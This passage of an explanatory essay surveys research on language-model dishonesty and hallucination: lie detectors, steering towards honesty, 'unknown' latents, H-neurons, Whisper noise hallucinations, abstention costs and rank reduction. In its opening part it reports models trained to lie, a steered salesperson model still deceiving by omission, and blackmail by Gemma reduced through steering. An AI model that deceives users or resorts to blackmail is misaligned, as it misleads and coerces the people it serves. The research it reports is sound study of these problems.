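There is also little sign of a single dishonest trait behind all lies. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training a model to give final answers that contradicted its own reasoning, then testing it for dishonesty on unrelated tasks. The training changed the model, but by the same amount whether the final answers were true or false. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on models' lies, but the detectors barely beat simple prompting on unfamiliar cases. Detectors can fail for other reasons, but a signature common to all lies should have made the unfamiliar ones easier to detect.

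Still, a deceptive plan that relies on ordinary abilities can have a removable trigger. An instruction to lie can trigger the plan, and perhaps a representation of desperation can too, but both are separate from the abilities that carry it out. This would explain how steering towards calm could reduce blackmail while Gemma continued to write coherent emails. Anthropic reports that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested can also change how it behaves.

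However, if a model keeps the same goal, blocking one kind of lie may only make it deceive in another way. Huan and colleagues had a model play a salesperson over three rounds of conversation. Steering it towards honesty usually lowered its sales score, but it still sold more than prompted models that were equally honest. They also computed a direction running from lies of commission, which state a falsehood, to lies of omission, which leave out something important. They assumed the two were opposites, so steering away from one meant steering towards the other. When the model had to comment on a user's burnt cake, steering towards commission made it claim everyone who had tasted the cake had died of food poisoning. When steered towards omission, it said only, "It's quite an interesting flavor profile, isn't it?"

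## Does removing a hallucination feature make a model more truthful?

Stopping a model from lying can restore the true answer because the model still represents it. A model that hallucinates states something false without representing it as false, such as a birthplace for a basketball player who doesn't exist, so it may have no true answer to restore. A repair can make such a model more truthful by replacing its false answers with correct ones or with abstentions, where the model says it doesn't know. Some experiments on hallucination appear to contradict each other because some measured correct answers and others measured abstentions.

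### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues looked for an internal signal of whether a model knows anything about the name in a question. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the names in between. They then recorded which sparse autoencoder latents were active at the last token of each name and gave every latent a score:

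s = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

A latent active on 90% of unknown players and 10% of known ones would score 0.8 for players (0.9 − 0.1). Such a latent might respond only to obscure players, so the researchers chose the latent whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest. They also excluded latents active on more than 2% of random text. To find a latent for known names, they reversed the subtraction.

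The best latents were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" latent was active on Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and the "unknown" latent on Michael Joordan and *20 Angry Men*. On 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended, "unknown" latents were active more often and "known" latents less often, as expected.

The researchers next asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names and counted how often it declined to answer because it lacked information. Adding the "unknown" direction raised refusals to almost 100% for every type of name, while adding the "known" direction lowered them slightly. Removing the "unknown" direction from the weights sharply reduced refusals. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

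The model didn't know the answers to these questions, so in most cases where it stopped refusing, it must have invented an answer. It invents answers when the signal that should stop it is missing, so subtracting more of that signal makes it less truthful. Removal is also better evidence than addition of what the model normally does, because the added vectors were about twice as long as the activation itself.

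Adding the "unknown" direction also made the model refuse to answer a question about a famous player, perhaps partly by interfering with recall. Certain attention heads in later layers retrieve facts from the position of a name, and they attend less to unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction to a known name reduced that attention, and adding the "known" direction increased it.

However, a model can recognise a name and still lack the fact a question asks for, so Ferrando and colleagues also compared correct with incorrect answers, leaving out refusals. In an older Gemma chat model, one latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random incorrect answer higher than a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In ordinary text, this latent is active on sentences about undisclosed facts, such as a fire whose cause is still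 under investigation. So there was some sign of uncertainty inside the model even when it answered.

### Refusal as the default

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a March 2025 post from Anthropic, gives a related account of its model Claude. Claude declines to speculate by default and answers only when something inhibits this refusal. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* quotes the researchers as saying that a question about a familiar subject activates features that inhibit the refusal circuit. If the model recognizes the subject but lacks the fact, those features can still switch off the refusal, and the model invents an answer. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test with a made-up person, Michael Batkin. Claude declined to answer a question about him, but it started to hallucinate when the researchers added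 signals of familiarity.

This is a case of double prevention, because familiarity prevents the refusal that would have prevented the answer. Unlike the slack catapult, a language model that lacks the relevant knowledge still gives some answer once the refusal is gone.

In the Gemma account, the fault is a missing "unknown" signal, whereas in the Claude account it is the presence of a "known" signal that shouldn't be active. These would be the same fault if the two signals were opposite ends of one direction. But in Gemma 2 2B, removing the "unknown" direction had a large effect on refusals while adding the "known" direction had a small one, so the two are not interchangeable in that model.

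On Anthropic's account, subtracting the misplaced familiarity should reduce hallucination by restoring the refusal, but the model would still lack the fact. Sometimes the familiarity isn't misplaced. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that the model confidently answers "Dubai" in Arabic when it should say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The tower is a familiar subject, and turning down the familiarity could at best replace "Dubai" with an abstention.

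### Neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for individual neurons that signal hallucination. They put trivia questions to a model ten times each and kept only those it always got right or always got wrong, 1,000 of each kind, which filtered out chance errors. At the tokens that carried the answer, they measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer:

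contribution = |nw| / |feed-forward output|

Here n is the neuron's activation, w is its output vector, and the bars stand for length. They then trained a linear classifier to detect false answers from these contributions, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. The H-neurons are those with a positive weight, so a larger contribution from them makes the classifier more likely to label an answer false. They made up between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 3,000 of a model's neurons.

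The table shows the percentage of answers that the classifier classified correctly, followed by the percentage for a classifier that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4, 61.7 | 75.5, 59.4 | 91.1, 80.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0, 61.1 | 69.5, 52.8 | 86.6, 57.4 |
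| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9, 62.0 | 71.0, 56.0 | 71.9, 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6, 65.2 | 72.0, 61.8 | 95.9, 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1, 56.1 | 66.0, 52.9 | 43.1, 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7, 68.4 | 74.3, 66.9 | 96.7, 69.6 |

The classifiers were trained only on trivia, but most of them generalised well, although the one for Llama 3.1 8B did worse than guessing on questions about invented things. The classifiers also worked on the base models behind the chat models, so the neurons' link with false answers dates from pretraining.

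To test what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the models

- accepted a false premise, for example by describing a cat's feathers,
- followed a misleading passage in the prompt,
- gave up a correct answer when the user objected,
- complied with a harmful request.

All four generally became more frequent as the factor rose and less frequent when it fell below 1, though not smoothly in every model. Smaller models changed more than larger ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even when doing so compromises truth or safety, and that answering a question without knowing the answer is one form of it. They also write that suppressing the neurons is not enough, because a repair has to preserve helpfulness. For example, suppression that makes a model ignore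 a wrong passage in the prompt could also make it ignore a correct one that the user wants it to follow.

### Silencing the neurons

In 2026, other researchers tested whether silencing such neurons makes answers more accurate. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the search in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six domains: trivia, case law, the sentiment of financial news, school science, moral judgement and security flaws in code. Detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in the others. They transferred best between law and science, scoring about 0.7 in both directions. In one model, a detector trained on code scored only 0.21 on moral questions, so the neurons that signalled errors in code tended to signal correct answers on moral questions.

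The researchers then set the neurons to zero in three of the models and asked 200 new questions per domain. The hallucination rate rose by 0.0019, about a fifth of a percentage point. Tripling the neurons' activations instead lowered it by 0.0006. Neither change was statistically significant.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) found better transfer between sets of factual questions. A detector trained on trivia in Gemma 3 4B reached an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions. Gao and colleagues had also tested only factual questions, so there may be a fairly general sign of wrong factual answers that doesn't extend to errors in judging morals or code.

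When Cavus and colleagues silenced the nine neurons they had found in Gemma, accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. They present this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, but if the neurons were causing false answers, accuracy should have risen. Silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half the drop did not depend on which neurons they chose. In a medical version of the model, silencing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%, while silencing random neurons raised it to 50.4%.

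The selected neurons were not unique either. Of 22 neurons found across three datasets, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the selection. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, the classifier's penalty tends to keep one and drop the other somewhat arbitrarily. Repeating the search on resampled data gave sets that shared only 45% to 69% of their combined members. Silencing one set may therefore do little because near-copies remain. Removing directions helped to solve this problem for toxicity.

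Steering along whole directions has not worked well for hallucination so far. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied four models on four sets of medical questions. Their detectors reached AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.86, and 500 random neurons from the same layer did almost as well as selected ones. They then intervened at the best layer, using the top neurons, the usual difference of averages and the main axis of variation in the activations. Targeted steering did not differ significantly from the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Some of these tests had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers and could have missed an effect, but the larger tests showed no significant difference either. Interventions across several layers might still work.

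### Compliance and accuracy

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Gao and colleagues. Vaddi and Vaddi point out that they measured whether a model's answers were correct, while Gao and colleagues measured how readily a model goes along with a request.

In five of their six domains, the model had to choose from a fixed set of answers, such as positive or negative for a piece of financial news, so a hallucination was simply a wrong choice. If the neurons make a model more likely to answer rather than abstain, silencing them cannot help on such a task, because "I don't know" is not an option. The multiple-choice exams in the medical study have the same limitation.

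Cavus and colleagues let the model answer freely, but their scoring counted an explicit refusal as incorrect. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 of them correctly. An edit then makes it abstain on 20 questions it would have got wrong and on 3 it would have got right:

| | Correct | False | Abstentions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| After | 47 | 30 | 23 | 47% |

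The model gives 20 fewer false answers, but its accuracy falls by three points. An edit that only erased three facts would cause the same drop in accuracy. Evaluators have to count correct answers, false answers and abstentions separately to tell whether an edit makes a model more truthful.

How each team chose its neurons also matters. Gao and colleagues set the penalty strength partly to preserve performance on trivia when the neurons were suppressed, so their selection favored neurons whose suppression does little harm to that performance. Vaddi and Vaddi set the penalty strength for detection alone, and Cavus and colleagues used a fixed value.

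Silencing H-neurons can probably make a model less inclined to go along with a bad request, but it probably doesn't make the model better at finding the right answer. Even the effect on compliance needs more testing, because the over-compliance results come from one group.

### Fake citations

One study did find more correct output after silencing neurons. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for references on 50 computer science topics and checked 108,000 of them against a database and the web. The models got author names wrong far more often than the title or year. In Qwen2.5 32B, detectors for each part of a reference worked well on that part, with AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.92, but were close to guessing on the others, so errors in the author list seem to look different inside the model from errors in the title.

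The researchers selected 30 to 224 of about 1.8 million neurons for each part of a reference and set them to zero. The table shows the percentage of references in which each part was correct. A DOI is a publication's permanent identifier.

| Neurons silenced | Title | Authors | Year | Venue | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 17.5 | 48.5 | 41.2 | 54.6 |
| Title neurons | 82.8 | 20.2 | 54.5 | 41.4 | 55.6 |
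| Author neurons | 69.1 | 23.7 | 45.4 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| Year neurons | 77.8 | 23.2 | 46.5 | 44.4 | 59.6 |
| Venue neurons | 73.2 | 20.6 | 40.2 | 35.1 | 52.6 |
| DOI neurons | 77.1 | 18.8 | 42.7 | 40.6 | 55.2 |
| Random neurons | 59.9 | 15.3 | 40.8 | 35.2 | 49.1 |

Silencing the title neurons improved titles by 6.5 points. Silencing the author neurons improved authors by 6.2 points but made titles 7.2 points worse. Years and venues did not improve when their own neurons were silenced. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so a gain of six points means about six references. Silencing random neurons made titles 16 points worse, which is strange because so few neurons were involved and random ablation had almost no effect in Vaddi and Vaddi's work. The comparison with random neurons is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

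If the gains are real, the neurons may have been making wrong titles more likely than right ones the model had stored, as in the example of the ten candidate answers. But the prompts named a topic, not a particular paper, so the model could get more titles right by citing papers it had learned better, without correcting any title it had previously got wrong. Asking who wrote each paper on a fixed list would separate the two explanations.

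Amplifying the neurons had a much larger effect. When Chen and colleagues multiplied the title neurons' activations by four, only 4.7% of titles were correct. But they used random neurons as a control only for silencing, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from amplifying a few hundred neurons of any kind.

### When the right output is nothing

Subtraction should be most likely to work when the correct output is nothing, because then the model can't be missing a fact it needs. A speech recognition model, for example, should write nothing when a recording contains no speech. But OpenAI's Whisper often writes fluent sentences when the recording contains only traffic or a barking dog. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, in which some clips without speech were paired with unrelated text.

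In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Whisper from producing text for clips that contain no speech. Whisper has a filter that discards its output if the model puts the probability of "no speech" at 60% or more and has low confidence in the words it wrote. They counted a clip without speech as hallucinated if Whisper's output got past this filter. Steering 10 to 25 autoencoder latents in the part of the network that processes the audio lowered the hallucination rate from 72.6% to 14.1% in a small Whisper model and from 86.9% to 27.3% in a large one.

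For the large model, they compared several methods on recordings of city noise, and measured word errors on clear and on more difficult English speech:

| Version of Whisper large-v3 | Noise clips hallucinated | Word errors, clear speech | Word errors, difficult speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.0% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Selected attention heads zeroed | 24.1% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| The same heads fine-tuned | 15.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
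| Difference of averages added | 90.2% | 4.1% | 6.7% |
| Latents steered at one layer | 30.7% | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Latents steered at two layers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The attention-head results come from Calm-Whisper, an earlier method whose developers chose the heads using these same noise recordings, so the figures may overstate how well it works. Zeroing the heads, which is pure subtraction, removed about three-quarters of the hallucinations. It also raised word errors by half or more, which means the heads help with real speech too. Fine-tuning the heads removed even more hallucinations with almost no increase in word errors.

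Removal can fully fix the output for a single noise clip, where the model only needs to write nothing, but it doesn't fully fix the model, which also has to recognise when someone is speaking. A version of Whisper that never wrote anything would score perfectly on noise, so a good noise score can mean little by itself. For example, steering at the first layer of the small model cut hallucinations to 0.9%, but the word error rate exceeded 100%, which is possible because extra words count as errors.

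The steering that worked best for Aparin and colleagues involved adding as well as subtracting. They turned down latents associated with hallucination and turned up latents associated with its absence, including some that were inactive. When they steered only a few latents, this reduced hallucinations more than a variant that could only rescale active ones. They suggest that hallucinations may depend partly on missing latents. If so, Whisper sometimes lacks a signal that there is nothing to transcribe, much as Gemma sometimes lacks a signal that a name is unknown.

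Steering also did uneven damage. At two layers, it raised the rate of wrong characters in one set of Chinese recordings from 9.3% to 59.9%. Measuring only English word errors would not have revealed this increase. Part of the damage probably came from the autoencoder, which was not trained on Chinese speech.

### What abstention costs

A signal that researchers cannot use for steering may still be good enough to decide when a model should abstain. The medical detectors of Vankadaru and colleagues show what this would cost. Llama 3.1 8B gave false answers to 20.8% of the questions. When the researchers set the detector to catch 80% of those, only 47% of the answers it flagged were actually false. If the model abstained whenever the detector flagged an answer, their figures imply these results for 1,000 questions:

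| Share of false answers caught | Correct answers | False answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 792 | 208 | 0 |
| 50% | 718 | 104 | 178 |
| 80% | 605 | 42 | 353 |
| 90% | 527 | 21 | 452 |

When abstention catches 80% of the false answers, about 94% of the remaining answers are correct, up from 79% at the start. But the number of correct answers never rises above 792. The model no longer answers 166 questions that it had answered falsely and 187 that it had answered correctly.

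The number of correct answers lost for each false one prevented also rises quickly. Preventing the first half of the false answers, 104 in all, loses 74 correct ones. Raising the share prevented from 80% to 90% stops only 21 more false answers and loses another 78 correct ones. A hospital might accept that tradeoff, but someone using the model to revise for an exam probably would not.

This detector is an additive fix because it supplies a stop signal and leaves the model's activations alone. Subtraction can also lose correct answers, and it may be harder to control. For instance, subtracting the hallucination persona vector from Qwen also suppressed many of the true facts the model had recently learned. A better detector would block fewer correct answers, but even a perfect one would leave this Llama model with 792 correct answers and 208 abstentions, unless some of the false answers had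 kept the model from giving facts it had stored.

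## Is the fact missing or only out of reach?

A detector that flags a false answer does not show whether the model has learned the right one. A model that names the wrong national animal for Greenland may never have learned that the answer is the polar bear, or it may answer correctly when the same question follows a different introduction. If the model never learned the fact, someone has to supply it, but if it did, changing the prompt or the activations might be enough.

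### Errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, sorted the errors of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters into these two types. They used two large sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and put three correctly answered examples before each question. Each model answered every question six times, once by always picking the most likely token and five times with some randomness. They classed the error as ignorance if all six answers were wrong, counted the fact as known if all six were right, and set aside the few questions in between.

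They then asked the known questions again with four other introductions:

- Truthful: an instruction to be factual and precise.
- Persona: a request for help in the voice of an invented character.
- Alice-Bob: a story, with typing errors, about a weak student who only needs to pass a test.
- Snowballing: three other questions with false answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H.

When a model gave a wrong answer at this stage, it did so even though it contained the relevant knowledge. For example, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox when given a truthful instruction.

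Finally, the researchers tried to repair both types of error with an added instruction that told the model to be factual and precise whatever was wrong with the text. The table gives the range over the three models and two question sets.

| Introduction | Known facts answered wrongly | Errors despite knowledge repaired | Errors from ignorance repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4–12% | 17–34% | 1.6–2.4% |
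| Persona | 4–13% | 21–35% | 1.6–3.2% |
| Alice-Bob | 4–14% | 17–28% | 0.8–2.4% |
| Snowballing | 11–24% | 9–51% | 1.2–2.8% |

The difference between the last two columns is large, but part of it comes from how the researchers selected the questions. A model that has answered a question correctly six times out of six will often answer it correctly again under any new wording, while a model that has failed it six times will mostly fail again. In the Truthful setting, the repair nearly repeated an instruction that was already there, so it probably worked because it changed the prompt, not because it asked for the truth.

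The errors that models make despite knowing the answer also don't all come from something that can be removed. False answers in the prompt can be deleted. But the original prompt contained three good examples and the Truthful prompt only one, so some of those errors may come from the loss of two examples rather than from the added instruction.

In a follow-up paper, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) steered 48 attention heads by adding a multiple of the usual difference of averages, here correct answers minus wrong ones, computed separately for each type of error. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13–21% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer and 5–7% of the errors it made from ignorance. Steering brings in no outside facts, so Simhi and colleagues argue that it can only succeed where the model already has the knowledge. The 5–7% would then be mislabelled questions,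 or perhaps lucky guesses. Because this steering adds one average and subtracts the other, we can't tell from the result whether the wrong answers had something extra or lacked something.

### What six answers can miss

By these labels, most errors come from ignorance. Llama got about 31% of the TriviaQA questions wrong all six times. In the Truthful setting, it made errors despite knowledge on only 3.5% of all questions. But six wrong answers are weak evidence of ignorance. If a model gives the right answer one time in ten, five random samples will miss it 59% of the time. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, calling an error a confabulation only if it persists whatever one changes while the model runs. No experiment can try every change, so nobody can fully confirm that an error meets this standard.

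Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, took 1,000 samples per question and also looked inside the model. They asked three models of similar size about 1,700 facts concerning spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they compared every correct candidate answer with every incorrect one:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

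The score could come from the output, for instance the probability of generating the answer, or from a linear classifier that reads the activations after the model has processed the question and a candidate. On average, K was 40% higher in relative terms with the classifier than with the best output-based score. The researchers call this gap "hidden knowledge". It was 57% in Gemma and 14% in Llama.

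For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. Gemma gave BMW a probability of 0.76, perhaps because BMW makes an engine called B58. Gemma sometimes answered "Volvo", but never the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The classifier ranked both Volvo answers above all the BMW ones.

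Ranking a correct answer highly is easier than generating it. Letting the classifier choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy reached 32.0% when the correct answer was guaranteed to be among the candidates. The activations held usable information about many facts that the models could not turn into an answer without outside help.

### Encoded facts and known facts

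Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for stored facts without examining the model's internals, so they could test commercial systems. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions each. Two questions test whether the model has stored the fact. One gives the model the source passage up to the missing name and asks it to continue, and the other gives the same passage followed by a question. Four questions omit the passage; two ask for the second entity in the fact and two ask for the first. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those four.

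Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without. Thinking here means writing out intermediate text before the answer. The researchers graded each question by

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

They call a fact encoded if g exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two passage questions when the model answers without thinking. They call it known if g exceeds 0.5 on all four questions without the passage. Combining the two tests gives five profiles. Suppose the fact is that Oasis played their first concert at the Boardwalk club, and let the question "Which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club?" stand for all four.

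| Profile | Fills in "the Boardwalk" in the passage | Names Oasis without thinking | Names Oasis with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | usually |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

In the last case, the model might reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. If the model never named Oasis when answering without thinking, the six-answer test of Simhi and colleagues would classify all of the last four profiles as ignorance.

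The next table shows the percentage of facts with each profile in five of the models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were among the strongest models at the time of the tests.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
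| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. Across the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

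In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures became more common. Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more facts without necessarily getting better at accessing them. Their figures can also be read as showing that access improved, since the smallest model directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded and the largest about 47%. Recall failures grew because the larger models had many more stored facts to recall.

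Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. The share of encoded facts it recalled directly fell much further, from 84.6% to 63.3%. Recall was also worse when a question differed more from the training text. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed the order. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than those in the original order, so the models had apparently learned the association well enough to recognise the answer.

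### How far the result reaches

The two definitions set different standards, which widens the gap between encoded and known facts. A model that had a 93% chance of passing each question, independently of the others and with or without the passage, would pass at least one of two questions for 99.5% of facts but all four for only 75%. It would seem to have a serious recall problem even though the passage made no difference. Real questions about the same fact are not independent, so the true effect is smaller. The different standards also can't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 failed on 17% of encoded facts even when only the two questions in the original order counted.

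A model might also fill in a passage by inference, without having stored the fact. The passages are about 100 words long, and one that describes a young Manchester band playing small clubs narrows down the possible venues. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing names that are hard to guess and by switching thinking off. The smallest Gemma model filled in only 14%, so the passages don't simply give the answers away, although a larger model can make better guesses. Testing a model on passages about events after its training ended would show how often context alone is enough.

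The test can also make the opposite error and classify a stored fact as not encoded, because a model might store the fact but fail with both versions of the passage. Thinking recovered 5–20% of the facts that appeared not to be encoded, and this error may explain some of those cases.

Above all, these are Wikipedia facts, and developers tend to include Wikipedia in their training data. A figure of 95–98% says little about other kinds of fact:

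- A private fact, such as what a patient told a doctor yesterday, is normally absent from the training text. The model has nothing to recall, and thinking can only produce a guess.
- A recent fact is missing if it postdates the training data, like the new facts that Chen and Arditi taught Qwen2.5 7B.
- A very rare fact may have appeared once in an obscure document. Even the least visited pages in the benchmark are part of an encyclopedia that many websites copy, so for rarer facts encoding itself is more likely to fail.

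Someone has to supply the fact in the first two cases and often in the third, through a document or further training.

### How thinking brings a fact back

It is less obvious why thinking helps a model name a club than why it helps with a calculation. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons, mostly by experimenting on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The first is extra computation. The researchers replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length mattered, not just the switch to thinking mode. Each additional token gives a transformer another position at which to compute, and later positions can attend to the results. On one question set,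 however, performance declined once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

The second reason is that related facts help the model recall the one it needs. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered wrongly without thinking. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. The researchers then switched thinking off and put the list in the prompt with the tenth king removed, and the model still answered correctly. When they used meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king. Across both question sets, recalled facts worked clearly better than filler.

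False intermediate facts had the opposite effect. On the harder question set, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the thinking were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question.

The benefit also seems to depend on training. When Calderon and colleagues prompted the Gemma models to think step by step, the models became more likely to give a right answer at least once in eight attempts, but also less consistent. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, report that even models trained to reason do not, by default, reason as well as they could when recalling stored facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning.

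Thinking is an additive fix because it adds computation and new text. Unlike adding a document or correcting a weight, it doesn't require an outside source that contains the answer.

### Something useful, but perhaps no obstacle

A recall failure does not imply that something blocks the fact and that removing the block would release it. Experiments with hints show why. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models definitions and asked for the words. A Qwen model answered "isolationism" 21 times when the right word was "unilateralism". When it was told that the word began with u, it answered correctly in all 20 attempts. Across all the English words that models had failed to produce in 21 attempts, giving the correct first letter raised success by 50 percentage points compared with trying again without a hint, and giving a wrong letter lowered it.

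The letter may have helped by ruling out "isolationism", if that word was blocking the right one, or by adding information, if the definition alone was too weak a cue. Xia and colleagues also caution that their controls cannot distinguish retrieving a word from searching for any word that fits both the definition and the letter.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, did something similar with factual questions by starting the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in 16 models, counting only answers longer than one token. The hint fixed about two-thirds of the errors when the correct first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third when it ranked below the top thousand. The first group looks more like a close contest between answers, where removing a competitor might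 help. In the second group, removing a single competitor would help little because thousands of tokens may rank above the right one.

In the example of the ten candidate answers, ablating the competitor put the correct answer first because it already scored higher than the eight bystanders. Suppose that another model has encoded the fact, but the question activates it so weakly that the correct answer scores no higher than the bystanders. Ablating the competitor would then help no more than if the model had never learned the fact. If the model first recalled some related facts, the correct answer could rise above the competitor without anything being removed. Both cases would count as recall failures, but only the first has a removable cause.

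## Can removing something bring out an answer the model seemed unable to give?

Removing something has brought out the right answer in several experiments. In each, as in the ten-answer example, the right answer already had support but something else outweighed it. That support may be a stored fact, a skill, a word in the prompt or a detail in a picture.

### Cutting a weight matrix down

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, made models more accurate by deleting most of a single weight matrix. They used the singular value decomposition of the matrix W, written here as a sum of simple terms:

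W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term measures how much of one direction v the input contains and writes a proportional amount of another direction u to the output. The number σ sets the term's strength, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. Rank reduction keeps only the first k terms, which gives the closest approximation to W possible with k terms. Sharma and colleagues searched over the type of matrix, the layer and the fraction of terms to keep. They chose the best combination on 20% of the questions and tested it on the other 80%.

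Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, and CounterFact, a set of facts such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux (French). Each answer is a single token, and the model was counted as correct if that token was its first choice. Cutting the attention matrices had little effect. Cutting feed-forward matrices in the early layers made the model worse, but cutting them from about layer 20 onwards made it better. The best cut to a single layer raised accuracy from 13.3% to 24.1% without any training, and cutting several layers by different amounts raised it to 29.2%. Cuts to the input matrices of feed-forward layers raised perplexity on the model's training text only slightly, from 4.8 to 5.0.

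The set of correct answers only grew as the researchers cut more. A random disturbance would have made some wrong answers right, but it would also have made some right answers wrong. GPT-J's training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each question's subject and answer appear together in it. The largest gains came on facts that appear rarely.

To find out what the weak terms contributed, Sharma and colleagues looked at the questions the model answered correctly only after those terms were removed. The intact model had mostly answered them with words like "the", "a" or "of". When the researchers kept only the weak terms, the model gave either another such word or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language. They suggest that the matrix holds several conflicting answers, and that this conflict leads the model to output a generic word.

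The gains varied widely between models and tasks. On the same facts, Llama 2 7B rose only from 35.6% to 37.6%. On HotPotQA, whose answers run to many tokens, GPT-J went from 19.6% to 19.5%. The biggest gain came when GPT-J had to tell a person's gender from a short biography, where accuracy rose from 70.9% to 97.5%, but the loss also rose, from 3.86 to 4.20. The cut put the right word ahead of its rival more often, but it also lowered the probability the model typically gave the right word.

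### Why a late layer votes for "the"

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, gave the small model Pythia 1B the prompt "Madrid is located in", and it continued with "the north of Spain". Starting with "the" was not a mistake, but after rank reduction the model wrote "Spain" straight away.

| Next word | Probability, intact model | Probability after the cut |
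|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
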